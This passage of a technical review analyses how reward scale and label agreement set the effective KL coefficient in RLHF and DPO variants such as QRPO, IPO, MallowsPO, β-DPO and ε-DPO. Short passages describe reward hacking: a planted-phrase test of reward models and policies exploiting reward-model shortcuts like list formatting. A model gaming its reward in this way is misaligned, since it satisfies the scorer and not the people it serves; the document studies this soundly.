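PPO on raw rewards is the most relevant baseline for reward scale, but ranking changes the shape of the reward distribution as well as its spread. For the three Gaussian prompts from earlier, with reward spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2, raw rewards at β = 0.5 give an average divergence of 3.5 nats and an average win rate of 89%. With a divergence of 3.5 nats on every prompt, standardized rewards would give a win rate of 97% and quantile rewards 99%, so most of the gain in this example comes from equalizing the spread. However, the prompts are invented, and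 wins are measured by the training reward. An experiment would need a baseline trained on standardized rewards to separate the effects of shape and spread.

InfAlign-CTRL is designed to maximize win rate, so comparing methods by win rate also favours it. On helpfulness, though, it had the highest average judge score at a given KL divergence, so its advantage there didn't depend on using win rate.

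The comparison with GRPO is the closest to the missing baseline. Balashankar and colleagues sampled GRPO's groups from a fixed policy and gave each method 100 samples per prompt. The two methods had similar win rates with plain sampling, and InfAlign-CTRL did better with best-of-4. The paper describes GRPO as centring the rewards. If the code also divided by the standard deviation, both methods removed differences in scale, and their similar results suggest that choosing between ranks and standardized rewards matters little. If the code only centred the rewards, the raw scales remained, and the results suggest that scale mattered little on these data.

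The researchers also tested for reward hacking. They added a fixed phrase ("Sure" for helpfulness, a stock refusal for harmlessness) to the start of every preferred response in the reward model's training data, then put it on the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated reward models picked the better response more often than the uncalibrated ones, which the researchers take as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking. But exact calibration preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so it can't change which one scores higher. The difference must come from how the researchers trained the calibrated models or estimated the ranks. The result therefore provides little evidence about the reward scale, or about policies trained on these rewards.

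### QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues use the known normalizer to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives

β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = q(x,y) − β log Z.

With quantile rewards, the right-hand side is a known number for any response. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) therefore trains the policy by regression, minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. It can use responses from any source and needs only one per prompt. With raw rewards, Z is unknown and impractical to estimate from samples, so comparable methods train on pairs of responses, for which Z cancels.

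At the start of training, QRPO makes a response more likely only if q exceeds β log Z. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 0.77, so QRPO makes the top 23% of reference responses more likely on every prompt. With raw Gaussian rewards, the threshold lies σ_ref/(2β) standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy would make the top 31% of responses more likely on a prompt where σ_ref is 0.5, but the top 2.3% on a prompt where σ_ref is 2.

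The quantile estimate from n reference responses has a standard error of √( q(1−q)/n ). With n = 1, the estimate comes from a single comparison, so it is always 0 or 1. It is still right on average, and a regression can average out some of the noise over similar prompts. Increasing n steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference policy. When they came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses worked almost as well as more.

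The main experiments compared QRPO with three methods that train on pairs: DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that normalizes for response length) and REBEL. REBEL fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their raw rewards, so it has the same target as ordinary RLHF and keeps each prompt's reward scale. The researchers trained 225 models with each method, starting from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and chose each method's best settings on held-out prompts. Rewards for the chat tasks came from ArmoRM, a public reward model.

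The table's chat columns show length-adjusted win rates (%) against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows the percentage of tests that the models' programs passed on LeetCode problems.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air data | Llama, UltraFeedback data | Mistral, Magpie-Air data | Mistral, UltraFeedback data | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
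| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, although on Mistral with Magpie-Air its win rate without the length adjustment was lower than those of DPO and SimPO. The researchers couldn't repeat each training run, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

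REBEL keeps the raw reward scale, so it is the method to compare with QRPO for the effect of scale. It trailed QRPO by 3.7 to 10.3 points. The raw scale may explain some of that gap, but REBEL also differs from QRPO in training on pairs and keeping the original shape of the reward distribution. Policies trained with QRPO and REBEL both showed much less bias towards long answers than those trained with DPO and SimPO. Because REBEL shares this benefit without ranking rewards, it must come from using ArmoRM's scores directly.

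The settings of the chat experiments also make them weak evidence for the theory of uniform rewards. On Magpie-Air, QRPO used n = 1, so its training rewards were all 0 or 1. Its best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the regression's target log-ratio is about −3,325 for a response with a quantile reward of 0. A policy trained for one pass over the data is unlikely to get near that target, or to have the same KL divergence on every prompt.

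In the experiments, using ranks removed one adjustment to β when moving from chat to LeetCode, where reward differences were about ten times as large. The researchers raised REBEL's β by a factor of ten to match the larger rewards and by another factor of ten to keep the policy closer to its starting point. For QRPO, they needed only the second increase. Being unaffected by reward scale should also help across prompts within a task, but they didn't test that.

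Once a policy improves far beyond its reference, its responses beat nearly all the reference responses, so the ranks carry little information. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy and ranking again. Each round would then move the policy the same number of nats from the latest reference on every prompt. The earlier equivalence between k rounds and a coefficient of β/k would no longer hold, because it assumes rewards stay the same from round to round.

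### Trivial and important differences

Ranking discards the size of reward gaps. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt solve the user's problem, and the rest fail in various ways. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under quantile rewards raises the share of successful responses to 9.5%. Now suppose the responses to another prompt are nearly identical, and their reward model scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The optimal policy still raises the share of the top-ranked 1% to 9.5%. On this second prompt, training on quantile rewards moves the policy by 1.30 nats for no benefit, while training on raw rewards would move it by only 0.005 nats.

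Compression matters at the bottom of the distribution too. Suppose the worst 1% of responses to a prompt are dangerous and their raw rewards are 50 below the others'. Training on raw rewards at β = 1 practically eliminates them, while training on quantile rewards at the same β reduces their share only from 1% to 0.58%. A smaller β suppresses them further, but it equally suppresses the worst 1% on prompts where no response is dangerous.

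### Ties

When many responses share a reward, q is no longer uniform, and the treatment of ties becomes important. Suppose responses either pass or fail, and the reference policy passes with probability p. Under the quantile reward, a pass scores 1 and a failure 1 − p, so the gap is p. Under the calibrated reward, a pass scores 1 − p/2 and a failure (1 − p)/2, so the gap is always 0.5. At β = 0.1:

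| Reference pass rate | Optimal pass rate, quantile reward | KL (nats) | Optimal pass rate, calibrated reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | below 0.001 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 10% | 23% | 0.07 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.65 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 90% | above 99.99% | 0.11 | 99.9% | 0.10 |

None of the divergences is 1.30 nats. The calibrated reward acts like the raw pass/fail reward with β doubled on every prompt, so it doesn't equalize the divergences across prompts. The quantile reward is worse on hard prompts, because its effective coefficient on the raw reward is β/p, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, that is 100β.

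QRPO's standard formula for Z also fails when responses tie for the highest reward. At β = 0.1, responses with q = 1 should become ten times as likely as they are under the reference policy. This is possible with continuous rewards because very few responses rank close to q = 1. But if the reference policy solves a programming problem completely 30% of the time, all those solutions have q = 1, and their total probability would have to reach 300%. For rewards with fewer than about ten values, Matrenok and colleagues derive a version that estimates the probability of each value and calculates Z from those estimates, but they leave testing it to future work. On LeetCode, they used the share of tests passed as the reward, partly because it is closer to continuous, though some ties at 100% still seem likely.

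### Capping high rewards

A gentler alternative limits the incentive for very high rewards but keeps the reward scale below a chosen level. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with reward r_ref(x). They want a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. Comparing this with the tilted policy shows that the training reward must be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

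u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ).

The transformed reward u rises as fast as the raw reward far below the reference level and flattens out just below zero far above it. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. The effective KL coefficient on raw reward is close to β well below the reference level, 2β at that level, and about 56β when the reward is 4 above it.

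The cap limits how much transformed reward the policy can gain on each prompt, but prompts with a wider spread of rewards still give it a stronger incentive. If r_ref is the 85th percentile of the original policy's rewards, and two prompts have Gaussian rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, a response with average reward can gain at most 0.99 in transformed reward on the first prompt and 2.19 on the second.

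Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with PPO and a small PaLM-2 policy. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of rewards on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses, and the reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal. At every KL divergence they compared, policies trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate than those trained on the raw reward, under two separate judges, and produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. They also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model favoured, such as formatting answers as lists or advising the user to see a professional.

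The researchers used KL coefficients (β) of about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward and 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward to cover the same range of divergences on helpfulness. The transformed reward's cap shrinks reward gaps, so the same β constrains the policy more.

They also tried each half of the transformation alone. Subtracting r_ref(x) without the log-sigmoid didn't change performance, as expected for an offset. Applying the log-sigmoid with the same reference level on all prompts gave worse results than raw rewards, because a Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary offset on each prompt, so a fixed level can be too high on one prompt and too low on another.

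The full transformation helped even though it did not equalize the spread, so some of the benefit of quantile rewards may also come from limiting the incentive to pursue extreme scores.

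## How does the effect appear in direct preference optimization?

DPO has no separate reward model, so developers have no reward scores to standardize or rank. But the preference labels still imply a reward scale. The more consistently people prefer one response to the other, the further DPO's optimum departs from the reference policy on that pair.

### From the tilted policy to a loss on labels

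Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the tilted policy and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Two rewards on the same prompt share the term β log Z(x), so it cancels from their difference, which is all the Bradley–Terry model needs. Write y_w for the response a person preferred and y_l for the other, and define the log-ratio gap

h = log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

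The gap h is how much training has raised the log-odds of y_w over y_l, in nats. The reward difference, called the implicit reward margin, is βh. The predicted probability of the label is σ(βh), and DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(βh).

Suppose a share p of labelers prefer the first response in a pair, and let h be the gap in that response's favour. With unlimited labels, the expected loss is

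−p log σ(βh) − (1−p) log σ(−βh).

Its derivative with respect to h is β( σ(βh) − p ), which is zero when

h = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log( p/(1−p) ).

RLHF has the same target, because a fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap is logit(p) and the tilted policy divides it by β.

### Agreement sets the target

At β = 0.1, the target gap is about 5 nats if 62% of labelers agree, 20 nats if 88% agree and 46 nats if 99% agree. To get a target of 20 nats in all three cases, a developer would need to set β to about 0.025, 0.1 and 0.23, respectively. Label noise therefore changes the effective KL coefficient on utility in DPO too.

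A much larger gap between two responses need not mean a much larger KL divergence. On a prompt with only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, gaps of 5 and 46 nats give divergences of 0.65 and 0.69 nats, so the difference in agreement barely changes the divergence in this case.

As in reward-model training, a pair with only one label has no finite target of its own, so the gap DPO learns for it depends partly on when training stops. This is also true when the labels come from a reward model. If developers sample several responses and label the highest-scoring one as preferred, score differences of 0.01 and 10 produce the same label, so the labels don't give DPO the reward model's scale. REBEL regresses on raw reward differences, which carries that scale over to the policy.

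### When the reference prefers the worse response

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition that the original derivation left unstated. Let δ be a policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the other, and Δr the true reward gap. They prove that the optimal RLHF policy favours the preferred response only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β,

and state that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this holds for every pair in the data.

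The "only if" is too strong for the ideal case, where labels are unlimited and the policy is unrestricted. The optimal RLHF policy has δ = δ_ref + Δr/β, and DPO fits label probabilities with σ( β(δ − δ_ref) ). Both formulas appear in the same paper, and both hold whichever response the reference favours. In the ideal case, DPO therefore reaches the RLHF optimum even when that optimum still favours the worse response.

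The condition does show when a lower DPO loss fails to change which response the policy favours. Suppose the reference favours the worse response by 10 nats and β is 0.1. Whether training reverses that ranking then depends on how many labelers prefer the better response. If 88% do, the optimal policy shifts 20 nats from the reference and favours the better response by 10. If 62% do, the shift is only 5 nats, and the policy still favours the worse response by 5.

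A finite dataset adds another problem. As the gap grows, DPO's gradient shrinks. If the reference favours the worse response by 50 nats, the gradient's weight on a unanimous pair falls to about 1/75 of its starting value by the time the two responses are equally likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that training can get stuck in a region where the policy has improved on the reference but still prefers the wrong response. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, modifies the RLHF objective by adding a constraint that pushes the optimum to favour the preferred response. On a prompt with two responses, a strict constraint would act like a lower β applied only where the reference is badly wrong.

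The equivalence also depends on which responses people compared. DPO's loss contains only the difference between two log-ratios, so halving the probability of both responses leaves it unchanged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that controlling this difference does not keep each response's probability near its reference value. The probability removed from both responses can go to others that nobody labelled. RLHF penalizes that movement directly, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. In DPO, the effective KL coefficient describes the difference between the compared responses' log-ratios and may describe little of the rest of the distribution.

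### IPO's bounded target

The target gap logit(p)/β grows without limit as p approaches 100%, whatever the value of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 10 divides every finite target by 100, but the target at p = 100% remains infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative to DPO to address this problem. *Preference as Reward* reports their argument that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the labels and ignores the KL penalty.

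"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" defines a general objective as the average of Ψ(p) minus a coefficient τ times the KL divergence, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective reduces to that of RLHF and DPO. The logit magnifies small differences in p near 0 or 1, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 88% adds only 2.0.

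Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1. Its loss on a label is

( h − 1/(2τ) )².

For a unanimous pair, the loss is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), and increasing the gap further raises the loss again. When labels conflict, a share p of them pull the gap towards 1/(2τ) and the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ). The average loss is smallest at

h = ( p − 1/2 )/τ.

| Labelers who agree | DPO target gap, β = 0.1 (nats) | IPO target gap, τ = 0.1 (nats) |
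|---|---|---|
| 62% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 88% | 19.9 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite gap | 5.0 |

The same coefficient is stricter in IPO than in DPO, so comparisons within each column are more informative than comparisons between columns. As agreement rises from 62% to 99%, DPO's target grows by a factor of 9.4 and IPO's by a factor of 4.1. IPO therefore limits the influence of agreement but doesn't remove it. When each pair has one label and similar pairs have no conflicting labels, IPO gives every pair the same target, 1/(2τ), regardless of how consistently people would have chosen the same response.

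Azar and colleagues report that IPO outperformed DPO on illustrative examples. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes one of these as a synthetic bandit problem, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. Results on chat models are mixed. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces scores from an earlier report in which IPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The length-adjusted win rates were 20.3% for IPO and 26.8% for DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 35.6% and 40.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), IPO scored 43.4% and DPO 42.6% with the same Llama model. Bounding the target solves the theoretical problem, but these results don't show that the problem limits ordinary DPO training,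 which usually stops after about an epoch.

### A larger β can speed up early training

Before a pair reaches its target, β affects how fast the gap h grows. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's gradient weights each pair by β·σ(−βh), so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly relative to the reference get more weight. At the start, h is zero and the weight is β/2, so a pair with a larger β gets larger updates at first, although its target is closer to the reference.

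To see the size of this effect, suppose gradient descent acted directly on the gap of a unanimously labelled pair.

| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | Gap at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |

The larger coefficient produces the larger gap until both gaps reach about 7.6 nats, and the smaller gap after that. Real training differs in many ways, and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a factor shared by all pairs, though not differences between pairs. If β varies from pair to pair, a larger value can increase a pair's influence early in training and keep the policy closer to the reference on that pair later.

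### MallowsPO

Chen and colleagues want DPO to account for dispersion, meaning how far people disagree about the ranking of responses to a prompt. People are more likely to agree on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" than on the best American city to live in. They decompose the reward into two factors:

reward = dispersion factor of the prompt × scaled reward of the response.

The decomposition comes from a model of rankings that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. Each prompt has a central ranking of its responses and a dispersion parameter φ(x) between 0 and 1. The probability that a person holds a given ranking is proportional to φ(x) raised to the power of that ranking's distance from the central one. If φ(x) is close to 0, nearly everyone holds the central ranking, and if it is 1, all rankings are equally likely. For example, with three responses, φ(x) = 0.5 and distance measured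 as the sum of squared differences in rank, the central ranking has a probability of 65% and its reverse has a probability of 0.25%.

If k(y) is a response's place in the central ranking, with 1 the best, this version of the model gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( c(x)·( k(y₂) − k(y₁) ) ), where c(x) = −2 log φ(x).

The scaled reward is −k(y), and c(x) is the factor that multiplies it. Nobody knows the central ranking, but the DPO substitution removes it as it removes the reward. The resulting loss, MallowsPO-θ, is

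−log σ( c(x)·β·h ).

Ordinary DPO is the special case where c(x) = 1 for every prompt. A second version, MallowsPO-φ, measures distance as the number of pairs in reversed order and replaces the logistic curve with another S-shaped function.

### More weight, but a closer target

Chen and colleagues explain that when dispersion is low, c(x) is large and "assigning more weight to preference pairs" is the result. That sounds as if the policy should move further on prompts where people agree. The formula for the optimum implies otherwise. At the optimum, the predicted and actual preference probabilities match, so

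c(x)·β·h = c(x)·( k(y_l) − k(y_w) ), and therefore h = ( k(y_l) − k(y_w) )/β.

In MallowsPO, the dispersion factor cancels, so the target gap depends only on the difference in rank and β. For example, suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses next to each other in the ranking. On the first prompt, c is 2 and 88% of labelers agree, and on the second, c is 0.5 and 62% agree. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has a target gap of 20 nats on the first prompt and 5 nats on the second, whereas MallowsPO has a target gap of 10 nats on both.

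The paper's Proposition 4 likewise shows that MallowsPO-θ is DPO with a KL coefficient of β·c(x), or equivalently with the reward divided by c(x). (The paper's text describes the reward as "weighted by c(x)", but the formula contains 1/c(x).) Low-dispersion prompts therefore have a stronger KL penalty than under DPO, which offsets their larger reward scale.

Both descriptions are correct, because "weight" refers to the gradient. At the start of training, the first prompt's pair has four times the influence of the second's. If training stops early, the policy may have moved further on the first prompt, as in the early rows of the previous table. The dispersion scale disappears only near the optimum. The correction also gives one place in the ranking the same value on every prompt, so it removes differences in importance along with differences in agreement.

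### Estimating dispersion from entropy

The method needs a value of c(x) for each prompt, and most datasets have too few labels per prompt to measure disagreement. Chen and colleagues use the language model's own uncertainty instead. At each position in the two responses, they compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, average these entropies and divide by the largest possible value. The estimate is

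−φ* · log( normalized entropy ),

with the constant φ* chosen so that the estimates average 1 over the dataset. A confident model has low entropy, which gives a large factor. In Anthropic's dialogue data, a question about the capital of Kentucky had a high estimate, and a question about getting over a fear had a low one.

The estimate matched the true dispersion on rankings simulated from a Mallows model. It is less clear whether it tracks human disagreement. A model can spread its probability over many phrasings of an answer whose content nobody disputes, or concentrate it on one answer to a question that divides people. Because the calculation uses the tokens of both responses, two response pairs for the same prompt can also get different factors.

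The correction is also modest. On IMDB film reviews, nearly all estimates fell between 0.8 and 1.2, so the coefficients of two prompts rarely differed by more than a factor of 1.5. Equalizing the targets at 62% and 88% agreement requires coefficients that differ by a factor of 4. The estimates for Anthropic's dialogues were more spread out and more skewed.

### Does MallowsPO help?

For the main comparison, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was fine-tuned on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 then compared its responses with those of a DPO-trained model on the same kind of dialogue and on two other question sets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

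| Method and β | Anthropic dialogues | Stack Exchange | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MallowsPO-θ, 0.1 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| MallowsPO-θ, 0.5 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| MallowsPO-φ, 0.1 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| MallowsPO-φ, 0.5 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.7 |

MallowsPO won more than half the comparisons in every cell, though some margins were small. On IMDB, where the estimated dispersion barely varied, MallowsPO-θ performed about as well as DPO, as expected if dispersion is the source of the gains. MallowsPO-φ did better than both, reaching the same accuracy at a lower KL divergence. It also beat DPO in a bandit experiment with five options, 16 observed comparisons and no prompts. Differences between prompts can't explain that result, so some of MallowsPO-φ's advantage must come from the different curve.

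The experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raise a similar doubt. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Adding the dispersion factor raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6% to 43.1% for DPO, from 43.4% to 44.7% for IPO and from 50.0% to 51.9% for SimPO, with standard deviations of about 0.8 points. But every label came from a single reward model, so there was no human disagreement in the labels to correct. The factor may have helped by changing how much each pair counted during training. Chen and colleagues leave open why MallowsPO outperforms DPO and how the dispersion index contributes.

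### β-DPO

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adjusts β during training according to the implicit reward margin. The paper begins with an experiment on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, whose responses are often close in quality. The "high gap" version replaced every rejected response with one from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the low-gap data reduced a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, raising β improved performance.

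They concluded that easily distinguished pairs need a larger coefficient to prevent overfitting. This fits the theory, since such pairs have near-unanimous labels and very large targets. But the rejected responses in the high-gap data all came from one model, so the policy may also have overfitted to that model's style.

For a pair with margin M_i, measured at a base coefficient β₀, their rule is

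β_i = β₀ · [ 1 + α( M_i − M₀ ) ],

where M₀ is a running average of the margins and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a margin of 1 above the average gives β = 0.15, and a margin of 1 below gives 0.05. Applied to each pair, this would reduce differences in reward scale, because larger margins would face a stronger penalty.

Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. Wu and colleagues trained on mixtures of the two datasets and compared this rule with a fixed β and with one β per batch, based on the batch's average margin. With 10% high-gap data, the win rates were 50.2% for the fixed β, 49.2% for the per-pair β and 57.7% for the per-batch β. With 40%, they were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%, respectively. The researchers attribute the per-pair rule's failure to outliers, since the rule widened the distribution of margins. As written, the formula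 also gives a negative β to any pair whose margin is more than 1/α below the average, which could easily happen with a mislabelled pair.

β-DPO therefore uses the batch average. It also filters the data, keeping 80% of each batch and favouring pairs with typical margins. On Anthropic's dialogues, the win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, were:

| Method | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
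|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Batch-level β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for more of the gain in the small model, while the changing β accounts for more of it in the large one. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 21.0% to 23.6% for a Mistral model and from 40.4% to 43.4% for a Llama model, though the Mistral model's unadjusted win rate fell by 1.2 points.

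A batch-level β can't correct differences between prompts in the same batch, because all pairs in the batch share one coefficient. A prompt with 99% agreement still has a target more than nine times as large as one with 62%. With batches of 64 randomly chosen pairs, the average margin also varies between batches only about an eighth as much as individual margins vary, which keeps β close to its base value.

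### ε-DPO

Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, sets β separately for each preference pair. At every training step, it evaluates a slightly lower coefficient, β/(1+ε), and a slightly higher one, β/(1−ε). Training a separate model at each value would take too much compute, so ε-DPO uses the current policy and the reference to estimate those models' predictions. It extrapolates the current policy's logits (the scores that determine next-token probabilities) away from the reference by a fraction ε for the lower coefficient, and moves them towards the reference by the same fraction for the higher one.

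It then compares the log-odds of the preferred response under the three policies:

- If the log-odds fall steadily as β rises, the pair gets the lower coefficient.
- If they rise steadily with β, the pair gets the higher coefficient.
- Otherwise β stays the same.

After each update, the average of the coefficients in the batch becomes the new β. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

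The tilted policy makes the rule easier to interpret. If the extrapolation were exact for whole responses, the log-odds at coefficient β/λ would be the reference log-odds plus λh, so lowering β would raise the log-odds whenever h is positive. The rule would lower β on pairs where the policy already prefers the right response more than the reference does, and raise it on the others. The actual method works token by token, so it only approximates this. Lee and colleagues found that pairs given a higher β did have smaller margins on average.

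This is the opposite of β-DPO, which raises β when margins are large. Lee and colleagues want stronger training on confusing pairs, and a higher β increases the gradient there. They criticize β-DPO's per-pair rule for giving these pairs little weight and for treating the margin as a measure of data quality, which their examples show is not always accurate. They also criticize its batch-level rule because it can't adapt to single pairs and depends on how many examples each device processes at a time.

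From the standpoint of reward scale, ε-DPO moves β in the wrong direction. Pairs with large margins get a lower coefficient, which raises targets that were already high. The differences within a batch are small, because two coefficients differ by a factor of at most (1+ε)/(1−ε), or about 1.02 if ε is 0.01. The effect on the shared β may be larger. It could fall by up to 63% in 100 steps if most pairs got the lower value at ε = 0.01. Consistent with this, a larger ε made both KL divergence and performance rise faster during training.

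On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 26.8% for DPO to 35.6% with the Mistral model and from 40.3% to 46.4% with the Llama model. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.3% to 17.2% with Mistral and from 32.6% to 36.7% with Llama, and several other methods beat ε-DPO there with Mistral. In a test on Anthropic's dialogues with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ε-DPO's best win rate across four values of β was higher than DPO's. It also performed better at a given KL divergence than TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training.

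### Three rules that disagree

| Method | What shares one β | β is higher when | DPO's win rate | Method's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MallowsPO-θ | Each pair | Estimated dispersion is low | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| β-DPO | Each batch | Average margin is large | 40.4% | 43.4% |
| ε-DPO | Each pair | Margin is small | 40.3% | 46.4% |

The win rates are length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lee and colleagues copied β-DPO's score from the β-DPO report instead of training β-DPO alongside ε-DPO, and the three studies differ in data and settings. The ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain.

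All three rules reportedly improve on DPO, even though they don't all move β in the same direction. If the benefit came from giving each pair the right target, at least one of them should have done worse. Some of the gains probably come from changes in gradient weights, from filtering, or from a better average β. A fairer test would compare all three on the same data with the same average β, and include a control that assigns the same coefficients to pairs at random.

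### Coefficients for pairs and tokens

Later methods also adjust β for individual pairs or tokens. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese text, multiplies β for each pair by a factor that grows with the model's current reward gap. β-DPO also raises β as the gap grows, but Wu and colleagues found that doing so for each pair was unstable. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies β from token to token, so the policy can move further from the reference at some positions than at others.

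Less of DPO's derivation holds as the coefficient becomes more fine-grained. If the coefficient β(x) depends only on the prompt, the derivation still works, because β(x) log Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. If two pairs for one prompt have different coefficients, the term cancels within each pair, but the loss fits the pairs to two different tilted policies, and in general no single policy can match both. If each token has its own coefficient, the term no longer cancels even within a pair. *Se-DPO* notes that the preferred and rejected responses contain different preceding text at each position, so their normalizers generally differ.

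## How can the effective coefficient be measured and set?

Developers can estimate each prompt's effective KL coefficient before training, using only responses from the reference policy and their rewards. They can also use the estimate to predict how far training will move the policy on each prompt, then test that prediction by measuring the trained policy.

### Estimating the spread before training

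1. For each prompt, draw n responses from the reference policy.
2. Score them with the reward that training will use, without the KL term.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. This is σ̂, the estimate of σ_ref(x).
4. Compute σ̂/β. Its inverse, β/σ̂, is the effective coefficient on standardized reward.
5. Predict the KL divergence with the Gaussian formula, σ̂²/(2β²).

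With σ̂ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the ratio is 3 and the predicted divergence is 4.5 nats.

The sampling settings must match those of training. Ziegler and colleagues divided their initial model's logits by a temperature, 0.7 in most of their tasks, and used the modified model as the reference. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced more varied responses, and probably a wider spread of rewards than in training. The scores should also include any rules added to the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries without a line break in the right place. If the reference policy often breaks such a rule on one prompt, part of that prompt's reward spread reflects formatting.

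### Sampling error

For Gaussian rewards, the standard error of σ̂ is about σ/√(2(n−1)). The predicted divergence depends on σ̂², so its relative error is about twice as large.

| Responses per prompt | Error in σ̂ | Error in predicted KL |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 53% |
| 16 | 18% | 37% |
| 64 | 9% | 18% |
| 256 | 4% | 9% |

Eight responses per prompt, a common group size in GRPO, are too few to compare the reward spreads of two particular prompts. If both have the same true spread, their estimates will differ by a factor of 1.5 or more almost a third of the time. A histogram of σ̂ over many prompts therefore exaggerates how much reward scales differ.

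Estimating σ can be harder when rewards are not Gaussian. With exponential rewards, the error in σ̂ at n = 64 is about 18%, twice the Gaussian figure. On a pass/fail prompt with a 1% pass rate, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 responses pass, which makes σ̂ zero.

Measuring every prompt in a set of 50,000, with 64 responses to each, takes 3.2 million responses, more than the two million that Ziegler and colleagues used for a whole training run. A random sample of a few hundred prompts is enough to find out whether reward scales differ much, but not to correct each prompt.

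### Checking the prediction after training

The divergence on a prompt can be measured by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing log(π/π_ref) for each whole response, and averaging the results. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies training objectives that clip these log-ratios. The measurement should use unclipped log-ratios, because an average of clipped ones can differ from the true divergence.

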